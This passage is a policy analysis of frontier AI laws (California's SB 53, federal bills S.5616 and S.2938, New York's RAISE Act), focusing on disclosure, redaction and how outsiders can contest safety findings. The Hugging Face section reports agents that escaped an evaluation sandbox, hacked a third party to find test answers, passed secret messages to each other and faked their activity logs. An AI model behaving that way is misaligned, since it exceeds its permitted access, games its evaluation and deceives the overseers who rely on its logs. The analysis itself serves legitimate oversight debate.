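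Members of the public can also report incidents. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, they use the same confidential online portal as developers. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's, but it doesn't have to reply to either. Because the portal is for incidents, someone who thinks a company misjudged a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone would usually have nothing to report.

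OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and reports from protected employees (staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents) with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause allowing this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because those assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

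### Redactions

A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer itself decides what to redact. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

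For example, a developer might write that it cut two paragraphs on virus production because they could help an attacker. A reader would then know that the developer tested something in that area, and could ask why the results were dangerous enough to hide if the safeguards were adequate. If even naming the topic were risky, the developer could say less.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no clause that lets the Attorney General request the unredacted text. The office would have to rely on its general investigative powers, though the text should still exist because of the five-year retention rule. Nobody in government has to review redactions when a company makes them, or count them, so the state has no official record of how much developers have redacted since January 2026.

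The state can penalize an unjustified redaction more easily under SB 53 than under SB 1047, because it doesn't have to show harm or an imminent threat. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unjustified redactions presumably isn't compliant.

### Records requests and annual reports

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and protected employees' reports from California's Public Records Act. The legislature justified this by saying that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is plausible for a description of an unpatched security hole but much less so for a report that gives little more than a date and a short statement. The exemption covers both, and OES doesn't have to weigh the interests in each case.

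The exemption that shields incident reports from records requests isn't limited to reports from developers, so it probably also covers reports from members of the public.

The legislature required annual reports instead of public access to these records. From January 1, 2027, OES must report anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report, excluding anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must do the same for protected employees' reports. Both offices send their annual reports to the legislature and the governor. The law doesn't expressly require publication, but its records exemption doesn't cover the annual reports.

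Readers can't learn much about any one model from these annual reports, because the information has to be anonymous. OES's first report may also be very short, since most reportable incidents involve serious harm and may be rare. No annual report covers the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many there are.

### No approval, and few rules to comment on

Under SB 53, no agency approves frameworks, transparency reports or models, and none has to read the published documents. A developer can release a model it considers dangerous without violating SB 53 if its framework allows the release and its public statements are accurate. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

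The law also gives agencies very little rulemaking power. OES may adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's. Californians could normally comment on such a regulation, but it would only determine which reporting standard applies. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, taking into account "input from stakeholders". Only the legislature can make those changes.

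Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That cap is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047's cap for a first violation would have been more than $10 million for any newly trained model it covered. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no stated penalty.

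Ziosi and her co-authors write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That seems to overstate what SB 53 does. The state receives confidential reports and can go to court, but it has no duty to verify a particular finding, and the law gives it no special power to demand the tests behind that finding.

### What changed after July 2025

The version of SB 53 that went before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July would have made more information public. The committee also proposed amendments, including annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

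| Subject | July 2025 draft with committee amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about a new model | Published assessment results | Published summaries |
| Decision to release despite a catastrophic risk | Published reasoning, process and limits of the assessments | No specific duty |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Published by the developer | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
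| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | OES |
| Definition of covered developers | Attorney General could update it by regulation | Legislature decides, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The September 5 amendments added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the bill, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. Wiener later told KQED that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

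Losing the duty to explain a risky release probably hurt the public more than losing the audit. A developer would have had to publish why it went ahead, how it decided, and what its assessments couldn't show, which is the part of a finding that an outside expert most needs to dispute it. The audit gets most of the attention, and California returned to auditing in separate legislation in 2026, but compliance audits starting in 2030 would have come too late for the models of 2026. The public would also have had a chance to comment on the regulations on which developers to cover.

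### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public dispute came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

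OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that proxy tests had not shown such autonomy in the model and that internal experts agreed. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

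The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure it and an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

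The second answer is stronger, at least as a matter of good practice, because a framework doesn't constrain a company much if the company can settle its meaning in the same document that announces the model. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI had clarified the framework or changed it, and SB 53 allows changes if the developer publishes and justifies them within 30 days.

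SB 53 helped by making the framework enforceable, and an outside group could use the public documents to compare what OpenAI had promised with what it said it had done. But the group could only object after the release, and no official had to rule on the objection. A representative of the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53's minimum requirement was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

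### The Hugging Face hack

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that agents built on its models were responsible. The company had been testing the agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

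Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category on deceptive models might have applied.

Whether it did apply is debatable. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI's evaluation, a test of hacking skill on a set task, probably wasn't one, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew if the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages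 and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue.

Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining requirement, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy, because the hack caused little financial harm and was far from causing mass injury. OES may well have been right about the statute, but it's odd that officials must decide whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk before they are entitled to a report that would help them find out.

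The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out the deception category, which was the one that needed discussion.

Under the July 2025 draft, OpenAI would probably have had to send the Attorney General a report, because the draft's deception category did not require increased catastrophic risk and loss of control counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property".

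People learned of OES's conclusion, an individual safety finding, because legislators held a hearing and asked. SB 53 doesn't require OES to announce or explain such findings, and outsiders had no formal way to contest this one. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Most of what the public knows about the incident came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and the two groups OpenAI allowed to investigate, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the two groups to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying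 with SB 53".

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company, and the department asks anyone with information to come forward. The document says the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws" but does not name SB 53. A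 subpoena could give the state much more information than SB 53's short incident report would have, though the public might not see any of it. The attorney general's office also plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

In November, Ziosi and her co-authors still considered basic questions open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident information. They argued that California would have to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. Agencies could settle some of these questions through informal guidance, and SB 53 doesn't require them to consult the public on that guidance.

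### The imaginary finding under SB 53

Suppose the developer whose new model helps with biological weapons has more than $500 million in revenue. Its framework is already on its website, so the outside biologist can read how the company defines a dangerous biological capability and what it plans to do if a model has one. If she thinks the threshold is too high, she can say so publicly or write to the company.

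The developer tests the model and finds that it gives material help. It might still decide that there is no catastrophic risk, either because the help falls short of expert level or because similar information is publicly accessible elsewhere, which SB 53 excludes much as SB 1047 did. If it accepts that the risk is real, it might add safeguards and judge them adequate. OES then gets a summary if the developer has been using the model in-house and has assessed the risk of doing so. She can't see the summary, and nobody has to tell her that it exists.

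The developer publishes its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so the model is already in use when an outside reader first sees the report. It summarizes the assessment and its results, and says how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer has removed some of the biology, and notes that it did so for public safety. The reader suspects that the tests missed the hard steps, but the summary isn't detailed enough for her to be sure. She writes to the contact address, but the developer may not answer.

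If the framework promised a test of the hard steps and the developer didn't run one, she can report that to the Attorney General, who could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The Midas Project made a similar accusation when it said OpenAI had broken its framework. If the developer did everything it had promised but judged the safeguards too generously, there is probably no violation to report.

If the developer's revenue were below $500 million, it would have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the finding.

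## Federal licensing and testing bills from 2023 to 2025

California's two bills left each developer to decide when its model was safe enough to release. Several federal proposals from 2023 to 2025, none of which Congress enacted, would have given a government body some control over that decision through a license, a permit, a power to prohibit or a mandatory test.

A license or permit decision would also have given outsiders something to comment on before a release, if the bill allowed it.

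### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. That September, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a short framework for legislation. It called for an independent oversight body to run a licensing system. Companies would have to register with the body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

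To keep a license, a developer would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

These conditions mostly concerned how a company works, so a developer with a good testing program might have qualified for a license even if the oversight body had never examined the results for a particular model. The framework left Congress to decide later whether the body had to examine those results, how it would rule on applications, and whether anyone would have a right to comment on them. It was more specific about disclosure. Developers would have to tell users and other companies about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would run a public database of significant incidents.

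### The Center for AI Policy's permit system

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy and research group in Washington, wrote the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* as model legislation that congressional offices could adapt, and announced it in April 2024. The bill filled in much of the missing procedure. The blogger thezvi went through most of it clause by clause soon afterwards in *RTFB*.

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sorted AI systems into four tiers. A system trained with at least 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in most later bills, would have started in the second tier, and its developer would have had to test it every month. If it scored 80% on any of the specified benchmarks, it would have moved up to the "high-concern" tier, where developers would have needed permits.

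The agency would have issued four kinds of permit, for hardware, training, possession of model weights, and deployment. Each would have covered one system or one collection of hardware, and a substantial change would have required a new application. The agency would have scored applications against published considerations. For deployment, these included evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" (reliably does what its developers intend), a plan to monitor it and shut it down, and the risk that it could help with biological weapons or hacking.

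Under the bill, three randomly selected officials called AI Judges would have decided each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The judges could have attached conditions or asked for revisions. A company that lost could have appealed to a board that could reconsider the whole case, and then to a court.

The bill would have required approval before deployment and, for training, before the model existed. It also gave the agency a lot of discretion. One scoring factor was the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, and thezvi worried that a company could spend heavily on a system without knowing what score would be enough, or that officials could favor insiders. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Duffield's claim was too confident, because the courts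 haven't settled how far releasing a model counts as protected speech, but the worry about favoritism is a good reason to let outsiders see how an agency scores its applicants.

thezvi also thought the appeals worked backwards. The main danger, in thezvi's view, was a permit granted by mistake, yet the company was the one with several chances to win. A company that loses a permit will complain loudly, whereas a mistaken approval leaves nobody in the room with a reason to appeal.

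The bill may have partly addressed this. Jules Robins, another reader thezvi quotes, mentioned a "Deputy Administrator for Public Interest" and praised the bill for giving a second official the legal standing to contest an agency head who wasn't cautious enough. If Robins meant the same official both times, the deputy could have challenged a lax permit on the public's behalf.

That would make the model bill a limited exception among the federal proposals of these years. The deputy would still have been a government official who could choose which objections to pursue. An outside expert would have had to persuade the deputy to take up an objection, perhaps without seeing the application, since Robins also warned that confidentiality could stop the deputy from acting. Robins described no right for outsiders themselves to comment on an application or appeal against a permit.

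A year later the Center for AI Policy replaced the bill with another. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) describes permits "based on independent private audits", which would have moved much of the technical judgment to auditors. A federal office that issues such permits may hold only the auditor's report, which would leave less material available through public records requests.

### S.5616: a review office in the Commerce Department

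U.S. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) on December 19, 2024. His co-sponsors were the Republican Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

The bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce and authorized $50 million for it. An Under Secretary with national security experience, confirmed by the Senate, would have led the office. Its staff would have needed expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and eight other agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee.

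The office could have considered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It could not have considered the risk of a model escaping its developer's control unless the danger took one of those forms. The bill also covered only "deployment", which it defined as providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without a review.

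A covered model had to have used more than 10^26 operations in training and be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, the second condition might have excluded a model that no one outside the company had used yet, even though the review was supposed to happen before release. A court would probably have avoided that reading because it would defeat the bill's purpose.

#### What developers submitted

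Within a year of enactment, the office would have had to design an evaluation for developers to run on their own models. The evaluation would have measured how much a model raised the risk compared with what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. This comparison was demanding because a developer couldn't have excused its model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous one if that model was also covered.

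A developer seeking to deploy a covered model would have had to give the office:

- written notice;
- its findings from the evaluation;
- reports on how it had implemented the required standards for red-teaming (adversarial testing) and cybersecurity;
- any further materials the Under Secretary considered necessary for a review.

The bill set no number of days before release for filing the notice. The Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines by regulation.

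#### How the office decided

The Under Secretary could have chosen whether to review a model. In a review, the office would have used standardized rubrics to assess the developer's results and determine whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required a government official to make this kind of individual safety finding.

The review would have relied mostly on the developer's own tests, however. The bill didn't require the office to test the model, though the Under Secretary could perhaps have asked for access to it as part of the additional materials. The office would have had to spot any weak tests from the file.

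A review had to be finished within 90 days after the Under Secretary accepted the developer's notice, and the developer had to be told the result within another five days. If the Under Secretary concluded that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary could then prohibit its deployment but didn't have to.

S.5616 gave the office a veto over deployment but didn't require developers to obtain a license. The bill made it illegal to deploy a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but didn't expressly make it illegal to deploy one that was still under review or that the office had decided not to review. Unless the regulations added a waiting period, a developer could have filed its notice and released the model the same day. If the developer had released the weights, a prohibition three months later would have come too late to recover the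 copies.

The bill's 90-day waiting period began when the office accepted a notice, but the bill set no deadline for acceptance. A slow or cautious office might therefore have held a model back for more than 90 days.

#### Refusal and appeal

If the Under Secretary prohibited a model, the developer was entitled to an explanation and could receive technical feedback. It could ask for a second review, which the office had to prioritize and complete within 90 days. The developer could also ask the Secretary of Commerce to review the decision. The Secretary had 90 days to "confirm or change the determination".

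S.5616 didn't guarantee the developer a hearing as a party at either stage or give the Secretary a standard for deciding, though the developer could probably have sued after the decision. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 offers more protection against emergency orders. A developer could contest one at an expedited hearing where the government would have to justify the order, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

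Only the person whose model the Under Secretary had prohibited could appeal to the Secretary. Someone who thought the office should have prohibited a model could not appeal. Suing would also have been difficult, because that person would have had to show a concrete injury, and courts are reluctant to second-guess an agency's choice not to act where the statute says only that it "may" act.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Any other violation, including a developer's failure to submit its findings, would have carried a fine of up to $1 million per day.

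#### Confidentiality and public comment

S.5616 would have required the office to establish procedures to protect the "proprietary or sensitive information" that companies submitted. The bill had no other provisions on the subject and no public records exemption, so FOIA would have applied to the evaluation findings, with its usual exemptions.

A requester would probably have obtained little information. The office's procedures could have assured developers that their information would stay private, which matters under *Argus Leader*, the 2019 case on confidential business information, and officials could have classified some details about weapons.

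FOIA also requires agencies to make final orders in adjudications available for public inspection, subject to the same exemptions. An order prohibiting a model would plausibly have qualified, so the public might have seen a redacted version without anyone requesting it. A decision not to act against a model would have been less likely to produce such an order. As with the February version of SB 1047, the public might have learned more about models officials considered dangerous than about those they considered safe.

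The office's annual report to Congress would have included the number of reviews and their outcomes, but it would not have had to name the models or give reasons. If the office had reviewed five models and prohibited one, readers might still have been able to guess which one.

The general rules offered outside experts their best opportunity to give input. The Under Secretary had to issue these implementing regulations within a year, and they would normally have gone through notice and comment. A biologist could have argued, for example, that the evaluation should test particular laboratory skills or that the baseline assumed too much knowledge.

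The bill wasn't clear about how much of this would be in regulations. It directed the Under Secretary to "design" the evaluation, "establish" the baseline and rubrics, and "issue" red-teaming standards, but listed these tasks separately from the duty to make regulations. It called the red-teaming standards "required" in one section and "guidance" in another. Since the office could have fined a developer for ignoring the standards, a court would probably have treated them as a rule and expected a comment period. The office would have had a better case for writing its rubrics without public comment because they guided its own reviewers, although they would also have determined what counted as a sufficient safeguard.

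### S.2938: compulsory testing at the Department of Energy

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. They had proposed a licensing body two years earlier, but this bill would have the Department of Energy test models first and later recommend a permanent system to Congress. The bill remains formally before Congress until early January 2027. Meanwhile, the executive branch has chosen voluntary testing under a June 2026 order that states that it creates no licensing requirement, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes.

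The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (in which a system deceives its designers or operators), and significant erosion of civil liberties and healthy labor markets. This list is much broader than the one in S.5616, though a testing program could hardly measure such erosion before release.

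#### What developers would hand over

Every covered developer would have to take part in the program and provide the materials that the Secretary requests. These may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- its training data;
- its model weights;
- the interface engine or other implementation;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

This would give the government far more than S.5616 did. With the weights, the department could test the model itself instead of relying on a developer's account. The bill requires test protocols that match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques expected in the real world, so red teams would try to get around the model's safeguards as a sophisticated attacker would.

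The duty could also start earlier, because a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run. The Secretary could therefore request materials before a model is finished. The bill sets no fixed date for providing them.

#### Testing without approval

Under S.2938, no one may deploy a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce unless they comply with the duties to participate and to provide materials. The fine for violating either the duties or the deployment ban is at least $1 million per day, with no stated maximum. S.5616 capped the fine at $1 million per day. A developer that refused to comply with S.2938 for a year would owe at least $365 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation.

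S.2938 makes testing compulsory and enforces cooperation with a deployment ban, but it does not require approval before deployment. It sets no standard that a model must pass, and the Secretary cannot prohibit a model because of its test results. A developer that has cooperated fully can release a model even after an alarming report.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post about the bill, agrees that the department would get no regulatory oversight powers. But it calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and penalties "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that this would certainly become active regulation. The prediction is plausible because the bill calls for recommendations on licensing, though any licensing requirement would need another act of Congress.

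The Secretary might also gain some informal power over releases, because the bill never explains when a developer has participated enough. If the department asked for more materials a week before launch, the developer would have to provide them or risk daily fines. But if the department took a long time over its tests, the developer could argue that it had done its part and go ahead with the release. The bill doesn't expressly give the Secretary power to define "participate" by regulation.

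S.2938 includes no appeals process and doesn't provide for any refusal that a developer could appeal. A developer might still want to dispute a test result or a fine, but the bill provides no procedure for either and doesn't say which official or court would impose the fine.

#### Who would see the results

Under the program, the government would run its own tests and then write a formal report for each participating developer, identifying the risks it evaluated and the safety measures. The bill doesn't require the department to send the report to anyone else.

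The tests would be classified. "To the extent feasible", the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations of models, "to maintain transparency and reliability". Only people with security clearance could read the classified assessments, which limits their transparency, but an outside assessor could catch mistakes that the department's testers had missed. These assessments are also the only way an outside expert might work on an individual finding under either Senate bill. The expert would need an invitation and a clearance, and couldn't discuss the classified parts publicly.

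Classification would probably block most records requests, and trade secret protection would cover much of what the developers hand over. The bill doesn't specify whether the department should classify the report it gives to a developer, or whether the developer may publish it if it is unclassified.

State law might require some disclosure. S.2938 has no preemption clause, so a large developer would still have to publish the summary of its own risk assessment that SB 53 requires. It could probably redact anything it had learned from a classified test, citing national security and federal law.

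#### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. If the department used the full 90 days to set up the program, the first version might draw on only nine months of testing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The plan would have to:

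- summarize and analyze the test outcomes, including key trends and risks;
- recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures;
- propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing;
- suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need;
- evaluate the potential for tested systems to escape human oversight or approach superintelligence, with options for responding.

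Separately, the program would develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization".

Members of Congress might learn a good deal about individual models from the summary of test outcomes if the department included enough detail. The bill doesn't require the department to publish the plan, even in unclassified form. Notice-and-comment requirements wouldn't apply either, because a recommendation to Congress isn't a rule. A congressional committee could hold a public hearing on the plan, but the department would control how much witnesses knew about the tests behind it.

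Outsiders could probably comment if the Secretary proposed a new definition of the systems the program covers, because the bill requires the Secretary to do this by rule. The new definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Commenters could argue over the 10^26 threshold, for example, but not over a particular model's test results.

### What a search of the two Senate bills finds

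Five terms would probably appear if either bill had explicitly addressed public participation or secrecy. A bill creating a public records exemption would normally cite "Section 552", the part of title 5 that contains FOIA.

| Term | S.5616 | S.2938 |
|---|---|---|
| "Comment" | Absent | Absent |
| "Hearing" | Once, in the findings, about a 2023 Senate subcommittee hearing | Absent |
| "Publish" | Absent | Absent |
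| "Confidential" | Absent | Absent |
| "Section 552" | Absent | Absent |

Outsiders could still comment on S.5616's regulations and file FOIA requests under either bill, because general law already allows both. But they would have no right to comment on an individual finding or speak at a hearing about it, because neither bill provides one.

The drafters of both bills were mainly concerned with national security and may have assumed that nobody would want test results about biological weapons discussed in public. That explains why they would keep the details secret, but not why the office in S.5616 couldn't have announced that it was reviewing a model and invited experts to send evidence.

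### The imaginary finding under S.5616 and S.2938

Under S.5616, the imaginary developer runs the office's evaluation on its new model and finds that the model gives someone more help with a biological weapon than they could get without a frontier model. The developer adds safeguards, then sends the office a notice and its findings.

The outside biologist doesn't know that the developer has filed anything. The office can choose whether to review the file. If it does nothing, and no regulation imposes a waiting period, the developer can decide for itself whether to release the model, much as it could in California.

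If the office opens a review, officials must decide whether the safeguards are good enough, which is the judgment the biologist would most like to contest. They compare the developer's results with their rubrics and may ask for more material. If she happened to hear about the review, she could write to the Under Secretary. Nothing in the bill would stop officials from reading her letter, but they wouldn't have to answer it or put it in the file.

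If the office finds the safeguards inadequate and prohibits the model, the developer gets an explanation and can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary. The biologist might later find a redacted order on the office's website. If the office finds the safeguards adequate, she may learn only that the model is on sale. She can request the file under FOIA, but the office would be most likely to withhold the passages about which laboratory steps the developer tested.

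She would have had her best chance earlier, when the office proposed its regulations. If she had persuaded the office to include the hard steps in the evaluation, the developer would have had to test them.

Under S.2938, the Department of Energy asks for the model's weights and tests the safeguards itself. If its red team bypassed them in an afternoon and obtained useful instructions, the department would have better evidence than the office in S.5616 would get from the developer's own results. The department would then describe its findings in a formal report.

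The report goes to the developer, which can fix the safeguards or decide that the department has exaggerated the danger. The developer can release the model unchanged without violating the bill, provided it took part in the program and handed over what the Secretary requested. The Secretary can mention the problem to Congress in the next annual update, which might be months away.

The biologist could have seen the test only as one of the program's cleared assessors. She might then have told the department that its red team had missed a step, but she couldn't have warned the public about the classified results. Without a clearance, she couldn't have known that the government had tested the model and found that its safeguards didn't work.

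## State laws after SB 53: New York, Illinois and California's auditing laws

Congress enacted none of those bills, and the next frontier AI laws came from the states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed in September 2026, concern the auditors.

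New York and Illinois took most of the wording of their laws from SB 53, including its frontier AI framework, transparency report and redaction clause. A large developer in either state must therefore publish a summary of its risk findings by release day. The laws differ mainly in who checks the developer's work.

### New York's first text

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 looked more like SB 1047. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, as well as models trained on a frontier model's outputs for more than $5 million. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

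Before deploying a model, a developer had to test whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If it did, the developer could not deploy it, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains. The developer made that decision itself, without needing an official's approval.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the Attorney General could see the full protocol on request, and the developer had to keep it while the model was deployed and for five years after that. Developers had 72 hours to disclose a safety incident to both offices, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

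This text gave outsiders no right to comment on a finding. But an outside expert who thought a developer had misjudged a model could have told the Attorney General that releasing it was illegal, and the Attorney General could have checked the full protocol. Under SB 53, the expert's complaint usually has to be about a broken promise or a misleading statement.

### What replaced it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it. The signing followed what the bill's sponsors called "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*,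 2026).

The amendments repealed and replaced the original article. Lawmakers introduced them on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original article was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before Hochul signed the replacement, so it may technically have been in force for a few days. The amendments moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

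New York's amendments to the RAISE Act removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and the Attorney General's express right to see unredacted safety documents. They cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also adopted SB 53's definition of a large developer, including its $500 million revenue threshold.

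Hochul had a point about specificity, since the bill never said how much risk was unreasonable. Lawmakers removed the standard, though they could have defined the term or told an agency to define it in regulations, on which the public could have commented.

The framework and transparency report requirements in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly identical to California's, though Morrison Foerster calls them identical. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague paragraph that satisfies California's law might therefore fall short in New York.

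### The office in the Department of Financial Services

New York's main addition to the SB 53 model is a dedicated regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office is part of the Department of Financial Services. It implements the Act and charges large developers for the cost.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share. The statement only identifies the company, its addresses, its major owners and three contacts. Unlike a licensing agency, DIGIT cannot refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner.

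DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing, "after notice and hearing". The hearing is for the company as a party and concerns its paperwork. A year of fines would total $365,000, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily afford, but the Attorney General can also seek the larger penalties if a required document is missing.

The office receives two kinds of safety information:

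- reports of critical safety incidents, within 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred or has good reason to believe so;
- summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts.

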